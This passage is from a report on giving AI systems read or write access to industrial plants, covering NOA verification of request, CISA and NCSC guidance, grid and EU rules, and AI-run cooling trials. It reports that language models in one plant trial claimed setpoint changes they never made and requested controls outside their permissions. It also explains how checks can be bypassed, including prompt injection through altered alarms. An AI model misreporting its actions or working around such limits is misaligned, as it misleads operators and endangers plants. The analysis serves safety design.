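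Pakala and Diedrich give an example of a check that depends on the state of the process. Their prototype controls a water tank with an inlet valve and an outlet valve. An outside program may send a request to close the inlet, perhaps because of a supply problem. The system allows this only if the water level is above the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum thresholds. If these were 1 and 3 metres, it would accept the request at 2.4 metres and reject it at 1.8. A range check couldn't distinguish these cases, because "closed" is always a permitted valve position.

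### What the laboratory tests covered

Zhao and colleagues tested one valid request, which set HC10's stirring motor to 700 revolutions per minute, and seven faulty cases. The system made no change in any of the faulty cases and gave a reason each time. These cases included an unknown sender, an operator without the necessary role and a value outside the permitted range.

Each check worked on a simple example in these tests, but eight cases are too few to estimate the system's error rate. Operators entered the requests by hand because the cloud connection wasn't ready, so the tests involved no AI or other optimization software. Nobody tried to break into the computer or to find a harmful request that satisfied the rules.

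Judging by the sample rules, such requests may not be hard to find. The rule for motor speed has an upper limit but no lower one, so a request for zero would apparently pass and stop the stirrer. In some chemical processes, that could be more dangerous than running it too fast. The rule for starting the stirrer sets no limit on values, and none of the sample rules restricts how often a value may change. Zhao and colleagues offer these rules only as illustrations. A real plant would need stricter ones, and the system's protection would still depend on how well they were written.

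One exemption is more worrying because it is part of the design. Zhao and colleagues let an optimization program skip authentication and authorization if it runs on the gateway itself. They treat the program as trusted because only the system's manager can install it. This is reasonable when the manager can predict the program's behaviour, but less convincing for an AI model, because the manager may know exactly which model is running and still not know what it will request. The list of roles also doesn't restrict the exempt program, so it could make any type of request that the later checks allow.

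### Does a plant with verification of request have a write path?

Verification of request gives an AI system a write path whenever the rules allow at least one change without a person acting. To put this more formally, let *R* be the set of requests that the AI can send. Let *c*ᵢ(*r*, *x*) equal 1 if request *r* passes check *i* while the plant is in state *x*, and 0 if it fails. With *n* checks, the changes open to the AI in state *x* are

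*W*(*x*) = {*r* ∈ *R* : *c*₁(*r*, *x*) = … = *c*ₙ(*r*, *x*) = 1}.

The AI has no write path through this function only if *W*(*x*) is empty in every state the plant can be in. But the function exists to let some requests through, so a working installation always gives the AI a write path. That path is bounded if the rules limit both the values and how fast they may change, but the sample rules impose only some of these limits.

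The owner could make the acceptance step wait until an operator approves the specific change. The AI would then have no write path through this function as long as the software enforced the wait. This would give up much of the speed and labour savings that Zhao and colleagues expect from the system, and the protection would also depend on how carefully operators read what they approve.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against pairing two opposite diodes with software between them, and NOA's one-way exit and checked return form a similar arrangement. NOA presents the return as a control function with defined checks, so nobody should mistake the whole arrangement for a one-way link. But its protection depends on software. In the laboratory system, the program that collects data from the controllers also writes the approved values to them. An intruder who took over the computer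 running this program could probably use the program's access to bypass every check. The only remaining protections would be the controllers' own limits and any separate safety system.

Zhao and colleagues chose a single computer because it is easier to move, maintain and update. They also criticize an earlier design for running the checks in a cloud service, which they say exposed the checks to attack from a much larger network. That criticism seems right, but it supports keeping the checks inside the plant, not putting them all on one machine.

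If an owner has decided to let an AI system make changes, this arrangement is considerably better than a connector with a write switch. The AI never gets a direct connection to the controller, and the log records who requested what. The checks compare each request with fixed rules rather than having a language model judge it, so persuasive text in the description field has no effect on them. Prompt injection remains a danger because an altered alarm message could lead the AI to send a properly formed request that is within every limit but bad for the process.

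### Pilot installations

In one of the best-documented installations, Bayer uses NOA to monitor process analysers, which measure a product's composition during production. In the past, an analyser often reported only that it was defective, and a technician had to go to the device to find out why. With data on the analyser's condition over time, the technician can usually work out what needs repair before setting off. Beckhoff's *Compact NOA edge device comprising embedded PC, HART I/O terminals* (2023) describes the equipment as a small computer with HART terminals and an OPC UA server. Bayer added it without altering its control system.

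According to the joint report, by 2021 Bayer was collecting condition data from more than 4,000 measuring points, with potential savings of a six-figure sum in euros (€100,000 to €1 million), or roughly €25 to €250 per point. The report doesn't give the period for these savings or the installation cost. If the savings recur every year, they could easily pay for a small computer that serves many analysers, but would hardly justify new sensors and cables at every point. The figure is also only an estimate, and the companies behind the report want NOA to succeed.

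Other pilots have mainly tested whether the equipment works together. PresseBox reported that partners at the Höchst industrial park in Frankfurt connected a pilot plant to engineering software and showed that replacing a measuring device immediately updated the plant's documents. IEB Media's *Process-X* (2025) describes a later project at Höchst that fits an existing plant with a NOA gateway so its old field devices can send out data with little extra effort. For another test, BASF contributed a water-treatment demonstration plant, which Parmar's *Open process automation PoC in the chemical industry* calls an uncritical process. These are sensible places to start, but they reveal little about how NOA would perform over ten years in a large chemical works.

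In the German project KI-sy Twin, two Fraunhofer institutes and several companies are building a mobile demonstrator that combines industrial hardware, machine-learning models and a NOA gateway. According to an IEB Media article written by Moxa, a network equipment maker, a certified Moxa firewall protects the system. The one-way flow may therefore depend on firewall rules.

The project also uses large language models to write standardized descriptions of equipment where other software can't generate them. If a model assigned the wrong unit to a vibration sensor, every program that relied on the description would use the wrong unit too. When a description changes, for example after someone replaces a device, connected planning and business systems can apply or reject the change without human approval. Applying the change doesn't control the plant, but it could become a write path if one of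 those systems supplied settings that a controller later loaded automatically.

### Cost, slow adoption and the return route

A second channel means more equipment to buy and look after. The joint report acknowledges that companies are building a parallel infrastructure of gateways, data collectors and sometimes extra sensors, which their engineers will have to learn to manage. Yokogawa's *Verification of Request* argues that expanding the control system itself to carry so much data would cost more.

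Monitoring equipment can also be cheaper because its failure matters less. PROCESS Worldwide's *Overcoming Limits in Process Automation* quotes Klettner, an early advocate of NOA, as saying that software for optimizing a pump must be reliable, but not as reliable as the core control system. This argument is strongest where NOA reads data that devices already produce, and weaker if the owner has to install a second sensor beside each one the control system uses. It also applies less well to the return route, where a fault can change the process.

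NOA dates from 2016, but adoption has been slow. The joint report described it in 2021 as largely ready for the market, but NE 178 appeared only in 2025. Zhao and colleagues wrote a year later that industry had not yet fully implemented verification of request, although ABB and Emerson offer proprietary versions. Another Yokogawa article, *Hat NOA (k)ein Henne-Ei-Problem?*, asks in its title whether NOA has a chicken-and-egg problem. Manufacturers may hesitate to build products until customers want them, while customers wait for products to choose from.

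NOA's supporters reply that the technology already exists. Weber writes in *NOA Cooperation Kicks Off* that current products show companies can now extend the technology to many plants, and that a pilot plant will reveal problems while the detailed specification is still in progress. Working groups are also preparing certification tests, which would help buyers because, according to the joint report, some exhibitors at a 2018 trade fair put "NOA-inside" stickers on products that didn't comply.

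Critics of the return route may worry more about its later expansion than about its first version. An owner might first let an AI system adjust one motor within narrow limits. If this worked well for a year, managers would have good reason to add a second motor, widen the limits or drop the requirement that the unit be idle. Each step could be sensible on its own, and in the laboratory system an engineer can make such changes with an editing tool, without new equipment. Zhao and colleagues plan to connect cloud-based optimization software in a closed loop, where the software's changes affect the measurements that guide its next changes.

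NOA's safeguards are the plant owner's control of the rules and the log, which shows any widening of them. The owner could also require process safety engineers to approve each new rule, and could set an expiry date for temporary ones. These precautions work only if people follow them for as long as the plant runs. An owner who only wants monitoring can leave out verification of request and use a hardware diode as the gateway, so that widening the AI's authority would require new equipment. The AI could still recommend that the pump run more slowly, but an operator would have to make the change.

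## What governments ask for: the joint guidance of 2025 and 2026

A chemical company can follow NAMUR's recommendations with either a diode or a set of firewall rules, and government guidance leaves owners much the same choice. Between December 2025 and April 2026, cybersecurity agencies published three documents relevant to connecting an AI system to a plant. All three favour sending data outwards, but none requires a link that is physically unable to carry a command back. Some binding rules take account of how a plant is connected, though they weren't written for AI.

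### AI in operational technology, December 2025

CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote the first document for owners of critical infrastructure who want to use machine learning, language models or AI agents. They encourage owners to push data out of the OT network so that the AI can use it "without persistent access into the OT network". They prefer "push-based or brokered architectures" that move features or summaries out of the plant. Where data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfers and audited staging buffers, intermediate stores where the owner can log what passes through.

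A feature is a value calculated from raw readings for a model to use. If a vibration sensor on the waterworks' pump takes a reading every second, it produces 3,600 an hour. The plant could send only the hourly average, the highest reading and the minutes the pump ran. Outsiders would then learn less about the process. This matters because a model trained on process data may retain it for a long time, as CISA warns. But an hourly average can hide a brief fault.

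The agencies also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. But they don't rule out AI control, so an owner could follow the guidance and still give an AI system a write path. For AI that updates control logic, meaning the controller's own program, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene. They also want the plant to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation.

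The advice on language models is stricter. CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, since a model can invent a plausible but false answer. At the waterworks, cutting the pump's power when the water reaches 3.6 metres is a safety decision, but it is less clear whether raising the target from 3.0 to 3.2 metres is one. An owner might conclude that a language model may change setpoints as long as a separate safety system can stop the pump. A more cautious owner would keep the model away from any setpoint where a wrong value could cause harm. The guidance supports the cautious reading better when there is no independent safety system, but it doesn't settle the question.

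The reliability argument may weaken as models improve, but the advice about connections doesn't depend on it, because an intruder could take over even a very reliable AI system and use its access to the plant.

One example in the guidance is a predictive maintenance system with read-only access to plant data. The owner logs everything the system receives and produces, checks its predictions for outliers and ideally shows the results on the existing operator screens. "Read-only" describes a permission, and the example doesn't specify whether the connection could also carry write commands.

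Pushing data out also doesn't address AI that is already inside. CISA notes that some OT devices now have built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. It advises owners to make vendors disclose such features, to ask whether the product can run on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to keep control over switching the features off. An off switch is an access policy and, unlike running on site, does not remove a connection.

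The guidance is voluntary and, according to its disclaimer, imposes no requirements. In its press release, NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and a co-author of the guidance, worded the advice even more softly, telling owners to push data to a separate AI system "where appropriate".

### Outbound connections and brokers, January 2026

The British NCSC and its partners, most of whom also worked on the December guidance, describe their principles for connecting OT as goals rather than minimum requirements. One goal is to start every connection from inside the plant. A computer that accepts connections from outside has to keep a port open for them, and anyone who can reach the port can try to get in. If the plant starts every connection itself, it needs no such port at its boundary.

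Sometimes an outsider needs to reach the equipment, for example when a manufacturer's engineer has to repair a controller's program. For such cases, the NCSC recommends a broker, an intermediary in the DMZ that accepts the engineer's connection and relays it to the equipment. It also recommends just-in-time access, which the owner enables for a particular job and disables afterwards.

CISA and the NCSC use the word "brokered" for different things. In the December guidance, a brokered architecture moves data out of the plant. The NCSC's broker also lets someone outside the plant work on a device inside it. A supplier whose AI logs in through such a broker and adjusts a setpoint could accurately describe its product as brokered.

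The NCSC comes closest to asking for an AI that can watch but not operate. Under "separation of duties", it advises owners to ensure that monitoring, analytics and business systems have no direct control over OT assets. Such systems should "observe and analyse, not command or alter operations". This still leaves room for an AI to set a pump's hours indirectly, by saving a pumping schedule for a script to load. An owner could also meet the goal through permissions alone, by giving the AI an account that lacks write rights.

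The NCSC treats hardware controls as optional for higher-risk sites but doesn't define how high the risk must be. It gives some help by advising owners with limited money to consider what the equipment does, whether fail-safe systems back it up, how long a change would take and whether attackers are active. A small waterworks with a float switch wired into the pump's power supply might reasonably replace its default passwords before buying a data diode. A large one without such a switch has a stronger reason to buy the diode first.

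The NCSC also warns against using obsolete products as security controls. If a manufacturer stops issuing updates for a firewall, the owner has to replace the firewall or stop trusting it. This problem recurs with any boundary that relies on software.

### What comes back through an outbound connection

Suppose a program at the waterworks connects to an AI service in the cloud every minute and sends the water level over TCP. TCP needs replies, so the firewall has to let them in. It typically does this by stateful filtering, which the NCSC describes as tracking each connection and admitting return traffic without a separate rule. Unless the firewall also inspects the content, it checks only whether a reply belongs to a connection that the plant opened, so it would admit "new target: 4.5 metres" as well as "received".

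If the program in the plant reads only the acknowledgement and discards the rest, the AI can't change the setpoint. If the supplier later updates the program to also accept a new target and pass it to the PLC, the AI gains a write path, even though the firewall's rules haven't changed and no inbound port is open. The supplier may have a good reason for the update, such as letting customers adjust their pumps from a phone. The path isn't slow, either. If the program checks for instructions every five seconds, a command waits 2.5 seconds on average.

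MQTT, a publish-and-subscribe protocol, makes this even easier. A device in the plant opens a connection to a server in the cloud, publishes its readings and subscribes to a topic such as "pump settings". Whenever the AI publishes a message on that topic, the server sends it into the plant over the connection the device already opened.

| How the plant sends its data | What can come back | What keeps a new setpoint out |
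|---|---|---|
| MQTT client that also subscribes to topics | Any message on those topics | The client's subscriptions and program |
| Upload over TCP to a cloud service | A reply with any content | The uploading program |
| Upload over TCP to a database in the DMZ | A reply from that database | The uploading program and the security of the DMZ |
| UDP over an ordinary cable, with inbound traffic blocked | Nothing while the rule is in force | The firewall rule |
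| Diode | Nothing | The missing return channel |

An owner could call any of these push-based, but only the diode is an architectural restriction. CISA's phrase "one-way transfer patterns" rules out a subscription that brings in settings, but it could describe either a firewall rule or a diode.

The word "persistent" causes a similar difficulty. If a supplier's AI can log in only between two and four o'clock on Tuesdays, its access isn't persistent. The connection is open for about 1.2% of the week. This helps against an intruder who steals the supplier's password and tries it at a random hour. It helps much less against a faulty AI system that works during the permitted hours, because a write to a PLC takes a fraction of a second.

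The wording is too loose to serve as a test of whether an AI can operate equipment. If an owner wants to exclude writes, the contract should state that nothing from the supplier's system can enter the control network over this link, whatever the software settings. There is still a case for the loose wording. The same advice has to suit a village pumping station and a national grid, and a precise demand for diodes might lead small owners to ignore it altogether. Outbound connections also remove the exposed ports that opportunistic attackers look for, whatever the replies contain.

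### Zero trust, April 2026

CISA wrote *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. It applies the idea of checking every request, even one from inside the network, to plants. It concerns operational technology in general rather than AI. CISA (2026) emphasized asset inventories, supply chains, and identity and access controls when announcing it, and owners manage most of these through software and procedure.

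Parts of the guide lean towards policy. The agencies want owners to treat segmentation, the division of a network into separate parts, as a "dynamic, enforceable security policy" instead of a one-time architectural decision. They recommend separate read and write permissions for individual data points within a PLC. They also state that read-only remote monitoring can't be enforced without privileged access management, the software and procedures that control powerful accounts. That is true of a remote login, which could otherwise carry commands as well, but a diode enforces read-only monitoring without managing any accounts.

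Elsewhere the guide supports the use of hardware. It lists data diodes and firewalls among the usual tools for segmentation, and describes OT communication as mainly one-way, with plants pushing data out. The agencies also recommend sending security logs out in a way that gives the receiving system no control over the plant.

The remark about dynamic policy may be more compatible with restrictions built into the architecture than it sounds. Just before it, the agencies point out that people can bridge air gaps and misconfigure virtual networks, so isolation needs continuous checking. A plant with a diode can follow that advice by looking regularly for forgotten modems and new cables. But if "dynamic" means that the owner should be able to change the restriction quickly, a diode doesn't qualify, because its restriction is deliberately fixed in hardware.

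Emergency access is harder to reconcile with a one-way link. The guide calls such access non-negotiable, because strict access controls must never endanger safety. In a staffed plant, an operator can use the controls on site. At an unstaffed pumping station an hour's drive away, emergency access may have to be remote, which requires a connection that carries commands. The owner could keep that connection separate from the AI's data feed and switch it off at the station until someone needs it. While it is on, however, the station can receive commands from outside.

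| Guidance | Recommends | Permits | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in OT, December 2025 | Push-based or brokered transfer, one-way patterns towards the business network, a person in the loop | AI control with safeguards, including updates to control logic | Whether "one-way" means hardware, and which changes count as safety decisions |
| Secure connectivity, January 2026 | Connections opened from inside, brokers in a DMZ, analytics without direct control | Replies through firewalls, and remote access through a broker | How much risk justifies hardware, and what to do about indirect control |
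| Zero trust in OT, April 2026 | Segmentation, identity checks, continuous validation, mainly outward data flow | Privileged remote access and emergency accounts | When to choose a diode over a firewall |

### Does the North American grid reward one-way links?

Electricity companies in North America must follow cybersecurity standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards rank computer systems as high, medium or low impact by how much damage their failure could do to the grid. Some duties also depend on whether a system has External Routable Connectivity.

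NERC's glossary has defined this term as the ability to access a system from outside its electronic security perimeter "via a bi-directional routable protocol connection". A routable protocol is one whose messages can pass from one network to another, like those on the internet. A substation whose only outside link is a diode has no two-way connection, so it appears to fall outside the definition. A substation that pushes its data out over TCP does have a two-way connection, whichever side opened it. The three guidance documents do not distinguish these two designs as clearly.

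The distinction affects what a company has to do. According to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*, a standard that FERC approved in June 2025 requires companies to monitor traffic within the networks of all high-impact systems, and of medium-impact systems that have External Routable Connectivity. The article's paraphrase of that term's definition omits the two-way condition, so a reader could easily miss the consequence for diodes. A separate FERC order in the Federal Register (2026) approved new controls for low-impact systems, including detection of malicious communications at sites with external routable connectivity.

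The savings are probably modest. FERC estimated that the second standard would cost each small company $33,938, with about $19,000 for implementation and $14,938 for paperwork over three years. Removing the two-way connection would eliminate only part of that cost. The exemption is also easy to lose, since one remote-access line for a contractor would restore the connectivity and the duties that go with it.

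It is also not clear that the exemption is good for security. Malware can enter on a technician's laptop even if the only network link is a diode, and monitoring inside the network might detect it. A medium-impact site that installs a diode no longer has to do that monitoring, though it would be sensible for its engineers to do it voluntarily.

A small change to a definition can remove the incentive. NERC (2016) proposed a new definition for the corresponding low-impact term. The approved definition, like the main one, referred to a bi-directional connection, while the proposed one covered any routable communication that crossed the site's boundary, except certain time-critical signals between protective devices. Readings sent through a diode in a routable protocol would therefore have counted.

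External Routable Connectivity is one of 18 terms that NERC has revised. FERC approved the revisions in Order No. 919, published in the Federal Register (2026), to let companies use virtualization, which replaces physical computers with software versions that share hardware. A company that plans to rely on the two-way condition should check the new wording before it buys equipment. Unless a company adopts them early, the changes take effect on the first day of the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after the order's effective date of 26 May 2026, which works out to 1 July 2028. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives an earlier date, 1 April 2028.

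The same order moves the grid standards somewhat closer to zero trust. To let companies use other security models, NERC adjusted language that assumed a fixed perimeter. Two virtual machines on one computer may be separated only by software, so an access policy could be the only barrier between an AI system on one and a control program on the other. FERC accepts this because virtualization lets companies respond more flexibly to threats.

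### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act focuses instead on the consequences of an AI system's failure. As adopted in 2024, it classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property, and the definition doesn't mention write access.

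A system that only monitors can therefore be high-risk. The Act's introductory recitals give "systems for monitoring water pressure" as an example of a safety component in critical infrastructure. Suppose an AI at the waterworks receives pressure readings through a diode and warns staff before a main bursts. It can't move a valve, but if staff depend on its warnings and it misses one, people could be hurt. A system that predicts when a bearing will wear out is less likely to qualify if a wrong prediction only means an unplanned repair. Systems intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components.

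Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk class because they pose no significant risk, for example if they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The provider must document why the exemption applies. A one-way link could support the argument that a person makes every decision, but it wouldn't be enough for the pressure monitor, because staff might do nothing when it raises no alarm.

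Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A system that controls equipment can meet them, since none requires a one-way connection. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the list of uses that includes critical infrastructure.

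The same diode could thus relieve an American grid company of some duties without changing how European law classifies the AI behind it. The grid definition doesn't cover the risk that an operator acts on a false reading sent out through the diode. The European test does, but it gives a provider little reason to choose a connection that can't carry commands.

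## When the AI is given a write path: data centre cooling

In 2018, Google let an AI system run the cooling of several data centres, the kind of active control that CISA and its partners now advise owners to limit. For about two years before that, an earlier version had only advised the staff. This is one of the strongest cases against removing the write path, because Google published savings for both arrangements.

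### From advice to control

Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. The industry measures energy overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.5, for every 100 kilowatt-hours its computers use, a site uses another 50 for cooling, electrical losses and everything else.

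In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on temperatures, pump speeds, setpoints and other data from a data centre's sensors. One set of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE). Two more sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommending settings that would break an operating limit. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), data centre managers received the recommendations and decided whether to follow them.

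DeepMind tested the system at a live data centre and reported that it cut cooling energy by 40% and overhead by 15%, which implies that cooling made up about 37.5% of the site's overhead (0.15 ÷ 0.40). DeepMind described the saving both as "up to 40 percent" and as a consistent 40%, and illustrated it with a single typical day. The 40% figure is therefore better evidence of what the system could do in a test than of what it saved over a year.

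The operators learned from the AI's advice, for example to spread the cooling load across more machines. But Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The system that replaced the advisory one makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. If an operator took two minutes to read, check and enter each one, a single site would need 9.6 hours of work a day. Staff could enter one an hour instead, but the equipment would then run on settings calculated for weather and demand up to an hour earlier.

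With the AI controlling the cooling directly, the reported energy saving rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao measured the saving as the reduction in energy used per unit of cooling compared with before AI control, and they attribute the increase to additional data.

These percentages don't show that direct control saves more energy than advice. The larger figure comes from the advisory test and covers total cooling energy at one site, while the later figure is an average across several sites. Gamble and Gao also kept the AI within narrower limits, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. The clearest benefit of direct control was that it saved operators time.

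### Google's safeguards

Google's arrangement is a bounded write path, on which fixed checks limit what the AI can change. Each cycle has six steps.

1. The AI system, which runs in the cloud, receives a snapshot from thousands of sensors.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system estimates its confidence in each combination and discards those with low confidence.
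4. It checks its choices against safety limits that the data centre's operators have defined.
5. It sends the settings with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre.
6. The local control system checks them against its own limits and applies them if they pass.

Monitoring continues throughout. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the control system automatically switches to a neutral state, and an operator can end AI control at any time. The ordinary on-site rules then take over smoothly, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

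The local check protects best against an intruder, because someone who took over the cloud service could change the limits there but not necessarily those in the data centre. The intruder could still choose the worst settings the local limits allow. Those limits are an access policy, since the connection has to carry commands inwards for the system to work.

### Trials on alternate days

Gamble and Gao compared the AI with past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of their savings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, on a fairer comparison, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested a related AI system at a university cooling plant and in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The AI and the ordinary rule-based controls ran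 the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

The AI saved about 9% of the energy in one trial and about 13% in the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 9% saving to the university and describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment. Trane had tuned the ordinary controls beforehand, so the AI might save more at an average plant. But the AI saved less in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment had little spare capacity. Both trials took place between the warmer and cooler seasons, so a full summer could lower the average saving.

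Every five minutes, the system generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as chiller temperatures and the number of pumps. It considered only combinations that satisfied 59 rules about the settings themselves. A further 24 limits applied to later sensor readings, which the system could only predict. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the spread of their answers indicated the uncertainty. If *μ* is the average prediction, *σ* its standard deviation and *u* the upper limit, a combination remained available only if

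*μ* + *σ* ≤ *u*.

With a water temperature limit of 45 °F, a prediction of 44.6 passes if *σ* is 0.3 but fails if *σ* is 0.6. Of the combinations that passed, the system usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 on a full day of AI control, it favoured promising but uncertain combinations to learn from them. These combinations had to pass the same limits, but an owner who lets such a system keep learning still has to accept some experiments on working equipment.

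The AI kept within the sensor limits most of the time, about as reliably as the ordinary controls. Writing the limits was hard because the building managers had never had to state them so exactly. Some were too tight for either controller to meet, and others conflicted, so no combination of settings was permitted. Control returned to the ordinary rules in that case, or if the AI exceeded a limit by more than the tolerated amount. People on either side could also disconnect the AI. The building accepted the AI's settings only after an operator had turned on a switch.

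One of the AI's successes shows why the choice of limit matters. At times, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe. The AI learned to request 47 °F from the chiller to get 45 °F in the pipe, which saved energy. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same request could make the water 2 °F too warm until the AI adapted. A limit on the pipe's temperature would detect this, while a 45 °F limit on the request would have prevented the saving.

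### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Commercial products now control cooling directly. *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025) names Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics as examples. Vigilent has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008 and says its product has never caused an outage, because its safeguards provide full cooling if the AI has a problem. This is the company's own claim, but the safeguard is sensible because too much cooling mainly wastes electricity.

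Most operators remain wary of letting AI control equipment. The Uptime Institute, which inspects and rates data centres and employs Smolaks, surveyed 630 operators in 2025. Of these, 73% said they would trust an adequately trained AI to analyse sensor data or alarms, 35% to control equipment and 14% to change configurations. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that operators expected slightly less benefit from AI than a year earlier and still trusted it most for lower-risk uses. The institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026) reports that 37% of suppliers offer AI features, with cooling among the leading uses. Some of those features may only give advice, so the figure doesn't measure how many suppliers offer a write path.

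Smolaks argues that advice can't match the efficiency gains of full automation, though he gives no measured comparison. The potential gain also depends on the site. Donnellan and colleagues put the average PUE at 1.52 in 2026, while Google reports 1.09 across its data centres for 2025. A 15% cut in overhead, as in the 2016 test, would save 7.8 kilowatt-hours for every 100 used for computing at the average site, but only about 1.4 at Google's. This assumes that cooling makes up the same share of the overhead at both. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can expect.

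### A language model in charge of dry air

The cooling systems choose numbers for a fixed set of controls, but a language model can also ask for a control that nobody meant it to use. Joo and Kim (2026) tested this in *Narrow and Deep* on a working plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, which supplies a test chamber with very dry air like that used in industrial dry rooms. A PLC runs the plant's commercial chiller, air handler and drying unit.

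The model could change the plant only through one software layer, which applied the following checks in order.

1. The setpoint must be on the list for that run.
2. The value must be within the permitted range.
3. No person may have changed the plant's settings recently.
4. The change must satisfy the plant's limits on absolute values, step size, hourly change, cumulative change and waiting time between changes.

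If a command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back from the plant and recorded it. It also recorded refusals. The range check in Dell'Omo and Voltani's simulated pump controller corresponds only to the second check and part of the fourth.

Joo and Kim made 14 live runs with two language models, eight to raise the air's dew point and six to raise the chamber's temperature. They told the model the goal but not which setpoint it could use or what the limits were. The plant reached the target band in all eight dew point runs and four of the six temperature runs. The dew point runs took 15 to 21 minutes from the first accepted command, and the successful temperature runs took about an hour.

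The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen named a setpoint that wasn't on the list, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the step size. Eleven of the fifteen were for the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's own documentation, should be adjusted together with the one the model was allowed to change. A model that accurately captures how a plant works may therefore issue commands that are well-founded but exceed its permissions.

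The other checks caused no refusals. For example, nobody changed the plant during the runs, so the third check never had to stop the model from overriding a person. Joo and Kim's results support the list and the cumulative limit much more than the rest of the layer.

The cumulative limit also made the task harder because it allowed the supply air to change by only 3 °C in total, enough to warm the chamber by about 0.5 °C. The requested rise was 0.6 °C, although anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C counted as success. One temperature run ended after five consecutive refusals because the model kept requesting further changes. In the other unsuccessful run, the model issued no commands for over three hours but reported five setpoint changes, four of them with values supposedly read back.

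Models reported changes they hadn't made in at least four of the 14 runs. Operators who relied on those reports would have misunderstood the state of their plant, so Joo and Kim recommend using the layer's log as the record.

The layer doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour, but it is still an access policy. The plant's past incidents include a series of setpoint changes made from outside the server hosting the AI assistant, so the PLC accepts writes by other routes. An owner would need to make sure the model can't reach any of those routes.

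### Judging a program by what it would do

A list of permitted setpoints is less useful when the AI writes its own programs. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that writes the control code for an experiment that traps charged particles and manipulates them with lasers. The system blocks any call to the hardware that lacks an authorization for that call's exact contents.

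A filter first screens the code for recognizable misuse. It then runs the code in a simulator, which lists every operation the hardware would perform, such as setting a frequency or a voltage. The filter compares each operation with the device's limits. If the limit were 10 volts and a program raised the voltage by one volt 50 times, the simulation would show the voltage reaching 50, and the filter would block the program even though no single line set the voltage to 50. If the program uses a device for which the operator has set no limits, a person has to review it.

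Wang and colleagues tested the filter with 1,932 scripts, many of them written to get past it. It approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts and rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit. They designed it to catch an AI's mistakes, not to stop a determined attacker, and some deliberately evasive code got through. The simulator also doesn't reproduce every feature of the hardware.

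The method would be harder to use on a PLC program. The simulator returns a fixed value for each measurement, so a test covers only one of the paths the program might take. This works for a calibration whose steps don't depend on the measurements, but a PLC program is written to respond to them. If a simulator always reported a water level of 3.0 metres, the waterworks' pump program would leave the pump as it was, and the test would not show whether the pump stops above 3.2 metres.

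Even with this filter, Wang and colleagues kept the most hazardous equipment away from the model. The filter always blocks access to an oxygen valve. An oven that supplies atoms is connected through a separate link, and the model has no interface to it.

### Safe steps, harmful sequence

Wang and colleagues leave combined limits to the operator, for example on the total power of several channels that feed one laser beam. The same problem arises with setpoints. Take a server room where the air enters at *T* °C and the fans run at a fraction *f* of full speed. At full speed, the air warms by 12 °C as it passes the servers. With less air, each cubic metre absorbs more heat, so the air leaves at about

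*T* + 12/*f*.

The owner wants the air leaving the servers to stay below 42 °C. The AI may set the incoming air between 20 and 27 °C and the fans between 60% and 100%. Every ten minutes, it may raise the incoming temperature by one degree and reduce the fans by ten percentage points. At the starting settings of 20 °C and 100%, the servers warm the air by 12 °C, and this warming is inversely proportional to fan speed. Changing only one setting is safe even at its limit, because the air leaves at 27 + 12 = 39 °C or 20 + 12/0.6 = 40 °C. If the AI changes both to save energy, the air leaves at 40.1 °C after 30 minutes and 44 °C after 40 minutes, even though every command is within its permitted range and step size.

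| Limit | Result in this example |
|---|---|
| Range for each setpoint | Allows the overheating |
| Step size and waiting time | Delay it, so staff have longer to notice |
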